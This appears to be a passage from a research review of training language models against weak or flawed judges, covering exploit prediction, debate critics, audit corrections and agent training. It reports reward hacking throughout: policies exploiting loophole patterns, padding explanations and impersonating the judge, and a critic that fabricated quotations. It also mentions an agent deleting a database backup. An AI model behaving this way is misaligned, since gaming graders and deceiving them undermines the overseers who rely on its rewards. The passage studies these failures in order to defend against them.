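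Wang looked for a better predictor by screening eight candidates on the first eight combinations. The best one measured how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's score. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and tested it on three new judges without seeing the results. It put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while AUC got all three right. A random predictor would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive, but it illustrates how easily a predictor can look good on the runs used to choose it.

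### Which flaw the policy will find

A judge's error can spread only if the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two requirements in a measure called exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per step. If 2% of them are just "{" and the judge accepts these 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. If 0.5% are just "Thought process:" and the judge accepts these 90% of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The "{" response should spread first, even though the judge accepts "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

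Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such patterns with a 1.5B policy and seven judges. The policy almost never produced them by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They varied the rates between runs to separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from that of the judge's leniency.

Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two.

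Three of the judges were not used to develop the prediction rule. In the earlier runs, policies exploited only patterns with an exposure of at least 1.92. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the new judges. The AUC for separating exploited from unexploited patterns was 0.995 with exposure and 0.979 with the judge's false positive rate alone. Exposure was therefore only slightly better than the false positive rate at identifying risky patterns, but it was much better at predicting which one would spread first.

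Exposure also helps explain why a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit. Fine-tuning raised one verifier's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of problems on which the verifier accepted "{" from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

No policy exploited a pattern on easy problems, even at exposures up to 9.4. On hard problems, the judge rejects most of the answers in a group, so GRPO gives an accepted trick a larger advantage, about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems in these runs. An audit that uses only easy problems can therefore underestimate the risk.

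The main limitation is that exposure requires a list of patterns to look for. In Wang's runs, the accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic slip, which no simple detector would catch. A developer can instead add up the exposure of all wrong answers. Per response, this is:

risk score = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the judge accepts

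Zhou proposed this score, which correctly ranked settings by how much they inflated the judge's verdicts. It measures how much the judge rewards errors at step 0, but it doesn't predict which kind of error will spread.

Rewarded errors also don't necessarily spread, so predicting where they will occur doesn't predict how much harm they will do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied programming problems with about three tests each. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted those that passed these tests but failed a much larger set. The counts predicted on which problems wrong programs would be rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But wrong programs did not become more common over 400 steps, and a model trained with the larger set of tests ended only 0.2 points more accurate than one trained with the small set.

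### Over-accepting and ranking errors

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a program can calculate the correct reward exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the program can work out which of them determined the decision. The correct reward is high when the explanation cites those features and few others.

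The researchers then built flawed verifiers and measured the selection error of each, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. (A tie counts as half an error.) They trained a 4B model against each verifier for 150 steps. Its true score was 0.731 at the start:

| What the verifier does | Selection error | True score after training, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
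| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Checks only for missing features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to explain the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Two of these verifiers don't penalize explanations for including irrelevant features, so they score many explanations too highly. The model learned to exploit this by padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. At the end of training, the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision gave a score of 0.94, when the true score was 0.667.

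Errors that mostly preserved the ranking did little or no harm. Confusing related features or omitting one rule from a set of access rules barely affected the outcome. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a verifier that scores every answer 0.2 too high produces the same training signal as a correct one. A judge that only accepts or rejects can't be lenient in this harmless way, because any wrong answer it accepts earns the full reward.

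The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than the two that encouraged padding. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps its explanations all got the same reward and it learned nothing. Verifiers that gave scores that were too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave scores that were too low, for the same selection error weighted by the share of steps in which the model learned something.

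Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. Rewarding only sufficient features lowered the true score relative to correct rewards in all ten runs, and the drop was clear in seven. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The audit therefore predicts the kind of failure better than it predicts the size.

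They also trained a model against one language-model judge, which had a selection error of 0.09 and scored slightly too low on average. The trained model reached 0.865, about as high as with the correct reward. This result is encouraging but comes from a single run.

### The shelf life of a judge

Measurements at step 0 use answers from the untrained policy, and the judge may do worse on answers from a stronger policy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training judges to pick the right answer from a pair. The study used older models that solved 17–26% of a set of hard math problems and newer models that solved 42–50%.

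Three models were each trained as judges with three methods, using the older models' answers. All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Each pair needed one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so the newer models' pairs probably came from harder problems, which may explain part of the drop. But judges trained on the newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the older ones, so the older training data also caused part of the drop.

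A developer can therefore keep a judge useful for longer by retraining it, but this requires correct verdicts on the stronger model's answers, which are unavailable under weak supervision. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

### An audit to run before training

A developer with some checkable problems could combine these measurements as follows:

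1. Have the policy answer each problem many times, using the prompt and sampling temperature planned for training. Include problems that it rarely solves.
2. Have the judge grade every answer. Calculate its AUC, its true and false positive rates, and the risk score, separately for easy and hard problems.
3. Compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. Count how often the judge scores the wrong one higher or gives both the same score, and look for features that the wrongly favored answers share.
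4. Calculate the exposure of known tricks, such as padding, unsupported claims of correctness and fake comments from the judge.
5. Select the answer that the judge scores highest from groups of 4, 16 and 64. If accuracy falls as the groups grow, the judge's highest scores are unreliable. Zhou found that selection alone, without any training, could reproduce the inflated verdicts on code and competition math.
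6. Repeat the grading with answers from a stronger model, as a stand-in for the policy later in training.

None of the studies provides a universal passing score. The exposure threshold of 1.92, for example, comes from one policy and one training recipe. The results are more useful for choosing between judges or deciding which flaws to fix first.

The audit can miss rare tricks. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers to measure how often each pattern occurred, while a training run produced 76,800. A trick that appears once in 20,000 answers has an 18% chance of showing up in such an audit, but would appear about four times during training even if its frequency never rose. Tricks this rare did not become dominant in their 300-step runs, but a longer run would give them more opportunities to do so.

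It also gives little information about what happens after the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted in four runs that the more frequent of two patterns would spread first, but in three of those runs the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it.

How soon hacking becomes common depends on the training recipe and on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Policies that hacked more often at the start didn't always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. Changing the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate also changed when policies reached that rate.

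The simulator learns from a few real runs how rewarded answers change the policy's later behavior. After being fitted to ten runs with a 0.6B model, it predicted when hacking would typically begin in a 4B model under eight new recipes, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates based on five real runs of each recipe had an average error of 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much. A developer who does a few small training runs can therefore learn more about timing than from an audit at step 0, but only for hacks that a detector can recognize.

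Finally, the audit needs problems with known answers, as Iyengar's pilot for SPLIT does. Problems that nobody can check are likely to be harder, and Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems.

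## Helping a weak judge during training

Moya and colleagues proved that a judge's verdicts alone can't guarantee that training will suppress the errors the judge accepts, so a remedy needs information from another source. In debate, the strong model provides it by pointing out flaws the judge may have missed. In critique distillation, the weak model only comments, and the strong model uses its own knowledge to act on the comments. Audits show whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

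### Rewarding a critic for finding flaws

Earlier experiments mostly asked whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained 8B models to argue for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues instead used debate to supply the reward, and measured whether the solver's own answers improved:

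1. One copy of the policy, the solver, writes a solution to a math problem.
2. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The frozen judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes that accept the answer, as in the judge-only runs, and the critic gets the rest.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both roles share weights, and each gets about half of every training batch. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response.

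With debate, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth lasted much longer than in the judge-only runs. Accuracy peaked about 2 points higher and then leveled off instead of falling. For a developer without an answer key, the leveling off matters more than the higher peak. The solver also stopped impersonating the judge, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

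A critic helps if it makes the judge reject more wrong answers without rejecting nearly as many right ones. Suppose the judge alone accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. If critiques reduce these rates to 85% and 25%, the difference doubles to 60 points. If critiques instead reduce the rates to 60% and 30%, the solver's reward falls but the difference stays at 30 points, so the critic has added no useful information.

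### When the critic fools the judge

The critic is also trained against a weak judge, so it can learn to exploit the judge's errors. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favored long text. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle mistake.

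Even with a limit, the critic didn't become honest. Training produced the same behavior whether the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to what the standard judge reached with a critique alone, but a reply made no difference with the standard judge.

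Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable if the solver improves, because they discard the critic after training. They compare it to an attorney who argues one side as strongly as possible. A concurrent experiment they discuss partly supports this view. It used a similar setup on easier math problems, with a 30B Qwen policy and, in one version, an 8B Llama judge. The critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still kept rising. This can happen as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones, because training compares solutions to the same problem.

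The judge's verdicts stayed informative in only one of the two experiments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is partly because one experiment used easier problems. The Qwen policy could already solve most of them, so the other researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. That experiment's published curves also come from a single random seed. Neither result supports using the trained critic to check answers after deployment, where its honesty would matter.

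The critic may also be better at recognizing correct solutions than at persuading the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with correct labels, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

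Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak than the judge-only runs. All the results come from competition math, where the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. On a subjective task, the judge might have more trouble telling a merely persuasive critique from a sound one.

### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used critics that weren't trained alongside the solver. These runs did no better than the judge alone, and the researchers conclude that training both is essential.

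Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found little benefit from optimizing the critic. It approximated debate training with best-of-N sampling, without changing any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model, acting as the judge, scored every pair. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy when the judge saw no critique. Showing it an ordinary critique prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques gave no measurable further gain.

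The main experiment had only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit. Best-of-N also chooses among solutions that the untrained solver already writes. During reinforcement learning, the solver can gradually shift toward mistakes that a fixed critic overlooks, which may be why the critic needs to keep learning. An untrained critic could therefore work for a short run but fail in a long one.

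### What an untrained critic adds

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measures how much an untrained critic improves a weak judge's verdicts. A strong model writes an answer, and a second copy of the model, acting as the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The critic has no incentive to attack the answer, so the setup is more like assisted grading than a contest.

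Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its answer and no critic responds. Debate did better in five of eight pairings of task and models. But in ordinary reinforcement learning against a judge, the judge sees only the answer, so that is the more relevant baseline. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge classifies right and wrong answers:

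| Task | Strong model / judge | Answer only | With the strong model's defense | With a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
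| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |

Seeing a critique as well as the answer helped the judge a lot in three pairings and moderately in a fourth. In the other four, it made little difference or slightly lowered the score. The gpt-oss pair counts as a success on math only because the strong model's defense had misled the judge and debate reversed the effect. Further rounds of argument added little in any pairing.

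Where debate beat consultancy, most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, the kind of error a policy could exploit. After one reader objected that macro-F1 favors judges that accept and reject about equally often, Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results using the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and all five gains over consultancy remained.

In May, the first version of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributed the gains to judges that checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the June revision, Elasky and colleagues conclude instead that the judges probably mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases in a class that it gets right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and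 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop.

Deferring to the critic works well if the critic is a better grader than the judge and tries to be accurate. It becomes a weakness when training rewards the critic for every rejection. Before using debate as a reward, a developer should therefore measure how often the judge follows a critic that is wrong.

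### Letting the weak model comment

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the strong model writes several answers to each question, the weak model critiques each answer, and the strong model revises it. A critique can be as general as a suggestion to check a missing condition. The method, called on-policy critique distillation, keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance.

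The strong model then predicts each token of its original answer twice, once with the critique in the prompt and once without it. Training moves the predictions made without the critique toward those made with it. The next round uses new answers and new critiques, so the critiques address the mistakes the model is making at that stage.

On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a 14B model with a 3.8B critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions from GPQA, a 4B model with a 1.7B critic rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at its best checkpoint, but ended at 39.3%. The GPQA test had 121 questions, so the final gain is about one more correct answer.

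It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the critiques' content. In a test without training, the 14B model produced at least one correct response in 16 attempts on 77.8% of the IFEval prompts. With the weak model's critiques and a chance to revise, this rose to 90.8%. It was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so most of the gain may have come from the chance to revise rather than from what the critiques said. On GPQA, the same three figures were 83.8%, 90.4% and 83.3%, which suggests that the content mattered there. None of the reported training runs had the model revise without a critique.

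Filtering the critiques also requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. The answer key supplies this, so the weak model doesn't have to judge the answers. If a weak judge replaced the answer key, the original problem would return, because the filter could keep critiques that lead to convincing wrong answers.

### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to push the policy away from errors the verifier accepts, while the policy continues to train on the verifier's reward. Simply lowering the probability of the errors that audits find can also make correct answers rarer, because both depend on the same parameters. This happened early in one of their simulations.

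Their projected audit correction avoids this. Let g be the direction in parameter space that increases acceptance fastest, and h the direction that increases accepted errors fastest. The method removes the part of h that lies along g and pushes against what is left, written h⊥:

update = g − λ × h⊥

The correction is perpendicular to g, so at that moment acceptance grows as fast as it would have without it. Because Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, whatever probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct answers. Errors become less common when the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push toward them:

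λ × |h⊥|² > h · g

For example, let g be (1, 0) and h be (0.4, 0.3). Without a correction, acceptance grows at a rate of 1, of which 0.4 comes from errors and 0.6 from correct answers. Here h⊥ is (0, 0.3), so λ must be greater than 0.4/0.09, or about 4.4, for errors to shrink. With λ at 6, errors shrink at a rate of 0.14 and correct answers grow at 1.14. If h pointed in the same direction as g, h⊥ would be zero and the correction would have no effect.

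The guarantee holds only while the audits cover all the policy's accepted errors and the correction stays strong enough. Partial audits can also work if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the ones they miss.

Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task, in which ordinary training had left only 2.2% of responses correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The result from auditing a quarter is more interesting, since a developer who can audit everything could use the audits as the reward. But the task was unusually favorable. A real judge may accept many unrelated kinds of error, whereas this task had one main trick, which was common enough from the start that even a few audits would have found many examples.

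### How many audits, and who performs them

The number of audits needed depends on how rare the errors are. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Correcting the policy takes many more, because each update needs a fresh estimate of the direction to avoid. Suppose each training step produces 256 accepted answers and the developer audits a quarter of them. Those 64 audits will find no errors about half the time. Over 300 steps, the developer would need 19,200 audits, or 3,200 hours of work at ten minutes each.

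Auditing the same responses throughout training would take less work, but in one of Moya and colleagues' simulations with a small neural network, errors that the judge accepted remained common when the fixed set covered only a small share of the errors. Auditing responses more often where errors seem likely could also reduce the work. The developer then has to weight each error found by the inverse of its chance of being selected, and errors that had a small chance of selection make the estimate noisy.

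Once a task exceeds human ability, people can't supply these labels just by reading the answers. A stronger model could, but a developer who had a trustworthy one would probably use it as the judge. For some tasks the correct label becomes known later, for example when an experiment succeeds or a program fails in use. Waiting for these results may be too slow for every training step, but they could still show whether a finished run went wrong.

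Imperfect auditors could also make some errors more common. Because the correction doesn't slow the growth of acceptance, the probability it removes from errors an auditor catches shifts to everything else the judge accepts, including errors the auditor misses. If human auditors share a blind spot with the judge, training could favor mistakes in that area.

People may still be able to audit easier problems in the same domain. If a trick fools the judge on both easy and hard problems, penalizing it on the easy ones, where people can detect it, might also suppress it on the hard ones. But the policy could learn to use the trick only on hard problems. An experimenter could test this by auditing only the easy half of a dataset and using a hidden answer key to count the wrong answers the judge accepts on the hard half.

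## Weak supervision of agents that act over many steps

An agent that shops on a website or edits files takes a series of actions, and each action changes what it can do next. By contrast, a model that solves a math problem writes one answer, and nothing outside the model changes while it writes. The record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has five main parts:

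- the state, which is everything true of the environment, such as a store's whole database and the contents of the shopping cart
- the observation, which is the part the agent can see, such as the current page
- the actions available to the agent, such as searching or clicking
- a rule for how each action changes the state
- a reward, which often comes only at the end

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means the agent can't see the whole state, so it has to remember what it saw earlier.

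### One score for many steps

An agent's trajectory can range from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). If the only reward comes at the end, the training method has to determine which steps contributed to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

A common approach is to give every step in an attempt the same credit. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained web agents with a version of GRPO that compares whole trajectories and applies each one's advantage to all of its steps. If an agent clicks a wrong link, goes back and then finishes the task, the wrong click gets as much credit as the right ones. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because wrong clicks are more common in failed attempts.

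A judge's mistakes can undo that averaging. When the judge accepts a failed attempt, training reinforces every step, including the one that caused the failure. *OpenWebRL* also sums the updates from all steps instead of averaging them, so that long tasks aren't neglected. A wrongly accepted attempt with 30 steps can therefore have about three times the influence of one with 10.

Scoring each step separately hasn't reliably helped. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, had a 9B judge rate every step and added each rating to that step's reward. Compared with using only the average rating, this changed test success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across six settings. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave the judge the simpler task of picking out the important part of a trajectory. All four judges tested beat random selection,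 and good results didn't require the largest. However, a separate mechanism, not the judge, checked whether the agent had succeeded.

### Why short tasks can mislead

Small error rates add up over an agent's steps, as they do in step-by-step search, and this can also lower the PGR. Say a task succeeds only if every step is right, and the weak supervisor gets 95% of steps right, the strong student 97% and the strong ceiling 99%:

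| Steps in the task | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 90% | 45% |
| 50 | 8% | 22% | 61% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 37% | 12% |

The three models are the same in every row, yet PGR falls from 50% to 12%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Real agents can sometimes repair a mistake, but one mistake can also make the next more likely.

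Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, measured how agents' success changes as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks.

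Early planning mistakes were especially harmful because later steps depended on them. In one example, an agent deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data, so the data could not be restored when the move failed. Agents also lost track of their initial instructions. These models are now old, so the task lengths at which they failed are of little use for judging current models. But steady performance on short tasks does not predict the length at which performance will drop.

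Once tasks were long enough for scores to drop, different models had similarly low scores in three of the four settings. A weak-to-strong experiment on tasks that long would have almost no performance gap between the weak and strong models to recover.

Long trajectories are also harder to judge. Wan and colleagues gave an 8B judge the one screenshot that settled whether a task was complete, then added other screenshots from the same trajectory. The judge's precision (the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded) fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't have this effect. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-using agents, also found that the judges' main error was accepting incomplete tasks.

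### Learning from a weak agent's successes and failures

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to extend the original experiment to agents. It used three text environments: WebShop, a simulated online store; ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out elementary science experiments; and AlfWorld, where it does household tasks. The main weak model was Llama 2 7B, and the strong model was Llama 2 13B.

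1. They fine-tuned the weak model on expert demonstrations.
2. The weak model attempted each training task several times, with varied sampling settings. The environment scored each attempt from 0 to 1.
3. They merged the attempts at each task into a tree. Attempts share a branch for as long as they take the same actions after similar observations, and split where the actions differ.
4. They trained the strong model on the tree in one of two ways.

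The first way, Tree DPO, uses pairs of attempts that begin identically and then split, and trains the model to prefer the branch that leads to a better score. Because the attempts share a beginning, comparing them shows which decision affected the score.

The second way uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search goes down the tree many times, and at each split it takes the action with the highest value of:

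average score + γ × √(log(total visits) / visits to this action)

The first term favors actions that have led to good scores, and the second, weighted by γ, favors rarely visited ones. After the search, Ye and colleagues follow the action with the best average score at every split and fine-tune the strong model on the resulting path.

This search only revisits recorded attempts, whereas a game-playing program tries new moves as it searches. Because branches split but never rejoin, the chosen path repeats the actions of one of the weak model's attempts. The method is therefore close to picking the weak model's best attempts and imitating them.

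These are the average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| The same, then DPO on its own scored attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Strong model, Tree DPO | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong model, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
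| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

With tree search, the strong model beat the one trained on expert demonstrations by 11.6% on WebShop and 11.7% on AlfWorld. These are relative gains, equal to 5.9 and 6.0 points. (The paper also gives a WebShop success rate of 99%, which can't mean that the agent fully met 99% of requests, since the average reward was only 56.9.)

The pattern held for other models. Tree search raised Qwen2.5-14B from 71.7 to 76.1 on WebShop with a 7B supervisor, and Llama 2 70B from 65.1 to 70.4. A better supervisor helped more. Llama 3 8B gained 2.9 points on WebShop from Llama 2 7B's attempts and 4.5 points from Llama 2 13B's. More attempts per task helped only up to a point, and on ScienceWorld the score fell from 58.2 with six attempts to 54.9 with seven.

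Tree search, the better method, hardly uses failures, although the paper's title emphasizes them. Failures only lower a branch's average score, and the strong model never trains on them. Tree DPO, which gained less, trains on failures as the rejected half of each pair.

Ye and colleagues trained the strong model on its own scored attempts with ordinary DPO, but not with tree search. Without that control, the advantage of the weak model's attempts could come from the search.

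### Weak demonstrations, true scores

Although the demonstrations were weak, the scores in the tree were correct because they came from the environment's success criteria. The search used these scores to choose its path.

Suppose the task is to buy a red mug for under $10, and the weak model makes four attempts. A weak judge scores them as well, but it overlooks prices and likes mug B's glowing reviews:

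| First action | What follows | True score | Weak judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search "red mug" | Buys mug A, red, $8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Search "red mug" | Buys mug B, red, $14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Search "mug" | Buys mug C, blue, $6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Search "mug" | Leaves without buying | 0 | 0 |

With true scores, searching for "red mug" averages 0.75 and searching for "mug" averages 0.25. The tree search takes the "red mug" branch, then mug A, and the strong model learns to buy the right mug. With the judge's scores for the same attempts, the same algorithm still takes the "red mug" branch, by 0.9 to 0.25, but then takes mug B. The strong model learns to go over budget, and Tree DPO would train it to prefer B to A.

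Ye and colleagues therefore show that a strong agent can learn from a weaker agent's attempts when something reliable picks out the good ones. This is useful because small models are cheap to run, but it is weak evidence about whether people can supervise work they can't evaluate. The paper's theoretical guarantee has the same limit, because it assumes that a better policy would agree with every preference in the training data.

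The true scores also complicate the comparison with the ceiling. The ceiling model learned to prefer expert demonstrations to its own attempts and did not use the environment's scores, so the student had information that the ceiling model lacked. This may be why the student outperformed it on ScienceWorld.

### Agents trained on a judge's verdicts

Other experiments do use a model's verdicts as the reward. Wan and colleagues trained an 8B agent on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, using either the benchmark's own rules or one of three judges. They then compared how much the pass rate rose according to each reward source and according to the rules:

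| Reward source | Rise according to the reward source | Rise according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |

CUAJudge's verdicts on its agent improved the most, but the agent's score under the rules rose only about a sixth as much. OS-Themis was much stricter than the rules throughout, and its agent improved just as little.

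The rules are an imperfect gold reward. On another benchmark, a person checked 71 attempts on which a judge and the rules disagreed, and agreed with the judge on 48. Agents trained with SeekJudge also scored 3.3 points higher on test tasks than agents trained with the rules, averaged over six settings. But each setting had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and Wan and colleagues had calibrated SeekJudge's scores on about 1,000 attempts labeled by the rules.

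In *OpenWebRL*, Yang and colleagues trained a 4B web agent against two 8B judges. When the judge was an ordinary 8B model, the agent's reward rose, but its success on real websites ended up far lower than with GPT-4.1 as judge. When they first trained the 8B judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts, the agent's average success rate was 68.3%, against 68.4% when GPT-4.1 itself was the judge.

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found that a judge's training mattered more than its size. Their judge can request checks of the computer after the agent has finished. Without training, judges ranging from a 4B model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the true outcome on 68% to 70% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. A 4B judge trained on true outcomes reached 74%. When a 4B agent was trained with this judge's verdicts as the reward, the number of tasks it solved at least once in four tries rose from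 123 to 132 out of 280. With the untrained judge, it rose to 128.

The worst result comes from a robotics paper, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), in which a policy trained only on a vision-language model's rewards earned increasing reward but never completed the task.

This is thin evidence about weak supervision. In the computer and web experiments, the judges were about as large as the agents or larger, and the most successful judges had learned from true outcomes or from stronger models. Two related papers address other questions. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) calls its models agents but tests them on math and code problems with single answers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues use weaker models to repair the programs that check stronger agents' work, but don't train a stronger agent. None of these experiments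 combines long tasks, a clearly weaker judge as the only source of reward, and a hidden measure of true success.

### A stronger test

A full test would separate weak demonstrations from weak evaluation by varying who acts and who scores:

| | True score | Weak judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's attempts | Ye and colleagues' experiment | Weak demonstrations and weak evaluation |
| Strong model's attempts | Strong ceiling | The main test |

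The difference between the two columns is the cost of weak evaluation. For the main test:

1. Choose tasks whose final result a program can check, such as the contents of a file or database. Keep the program and its verdicts away from both models, and make sure the agent can't tamper with it.
2. Build versions of each task at several lengths, for example 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 necessary steps. Include lengths at which the strong ceiling still succeeds often enough to leave a gap.
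3. Choose a judge that is clearly worse than the agent at doing the tasks, and measure separately how well it grades attempts of each length. Show it the whole trajectory, so that missing information isn't mistaken for a lack of ability.
4. Train the strong agent with the frozen judge's verdict as the only reward. Don't use true scores to filter attempts, tune settings or choose when to stop.
5. Repeat the run with true scores. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports unstable training and limited gains from reinforcement learning alone on multi-step tasks, so a failed run isn't necessarily the judge's fault.
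6. At regular intervals, record the judge's acceptance rate, the true success rate and the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts, separately for each length. Have people read some of the attempts on which the judge and the program disagree.

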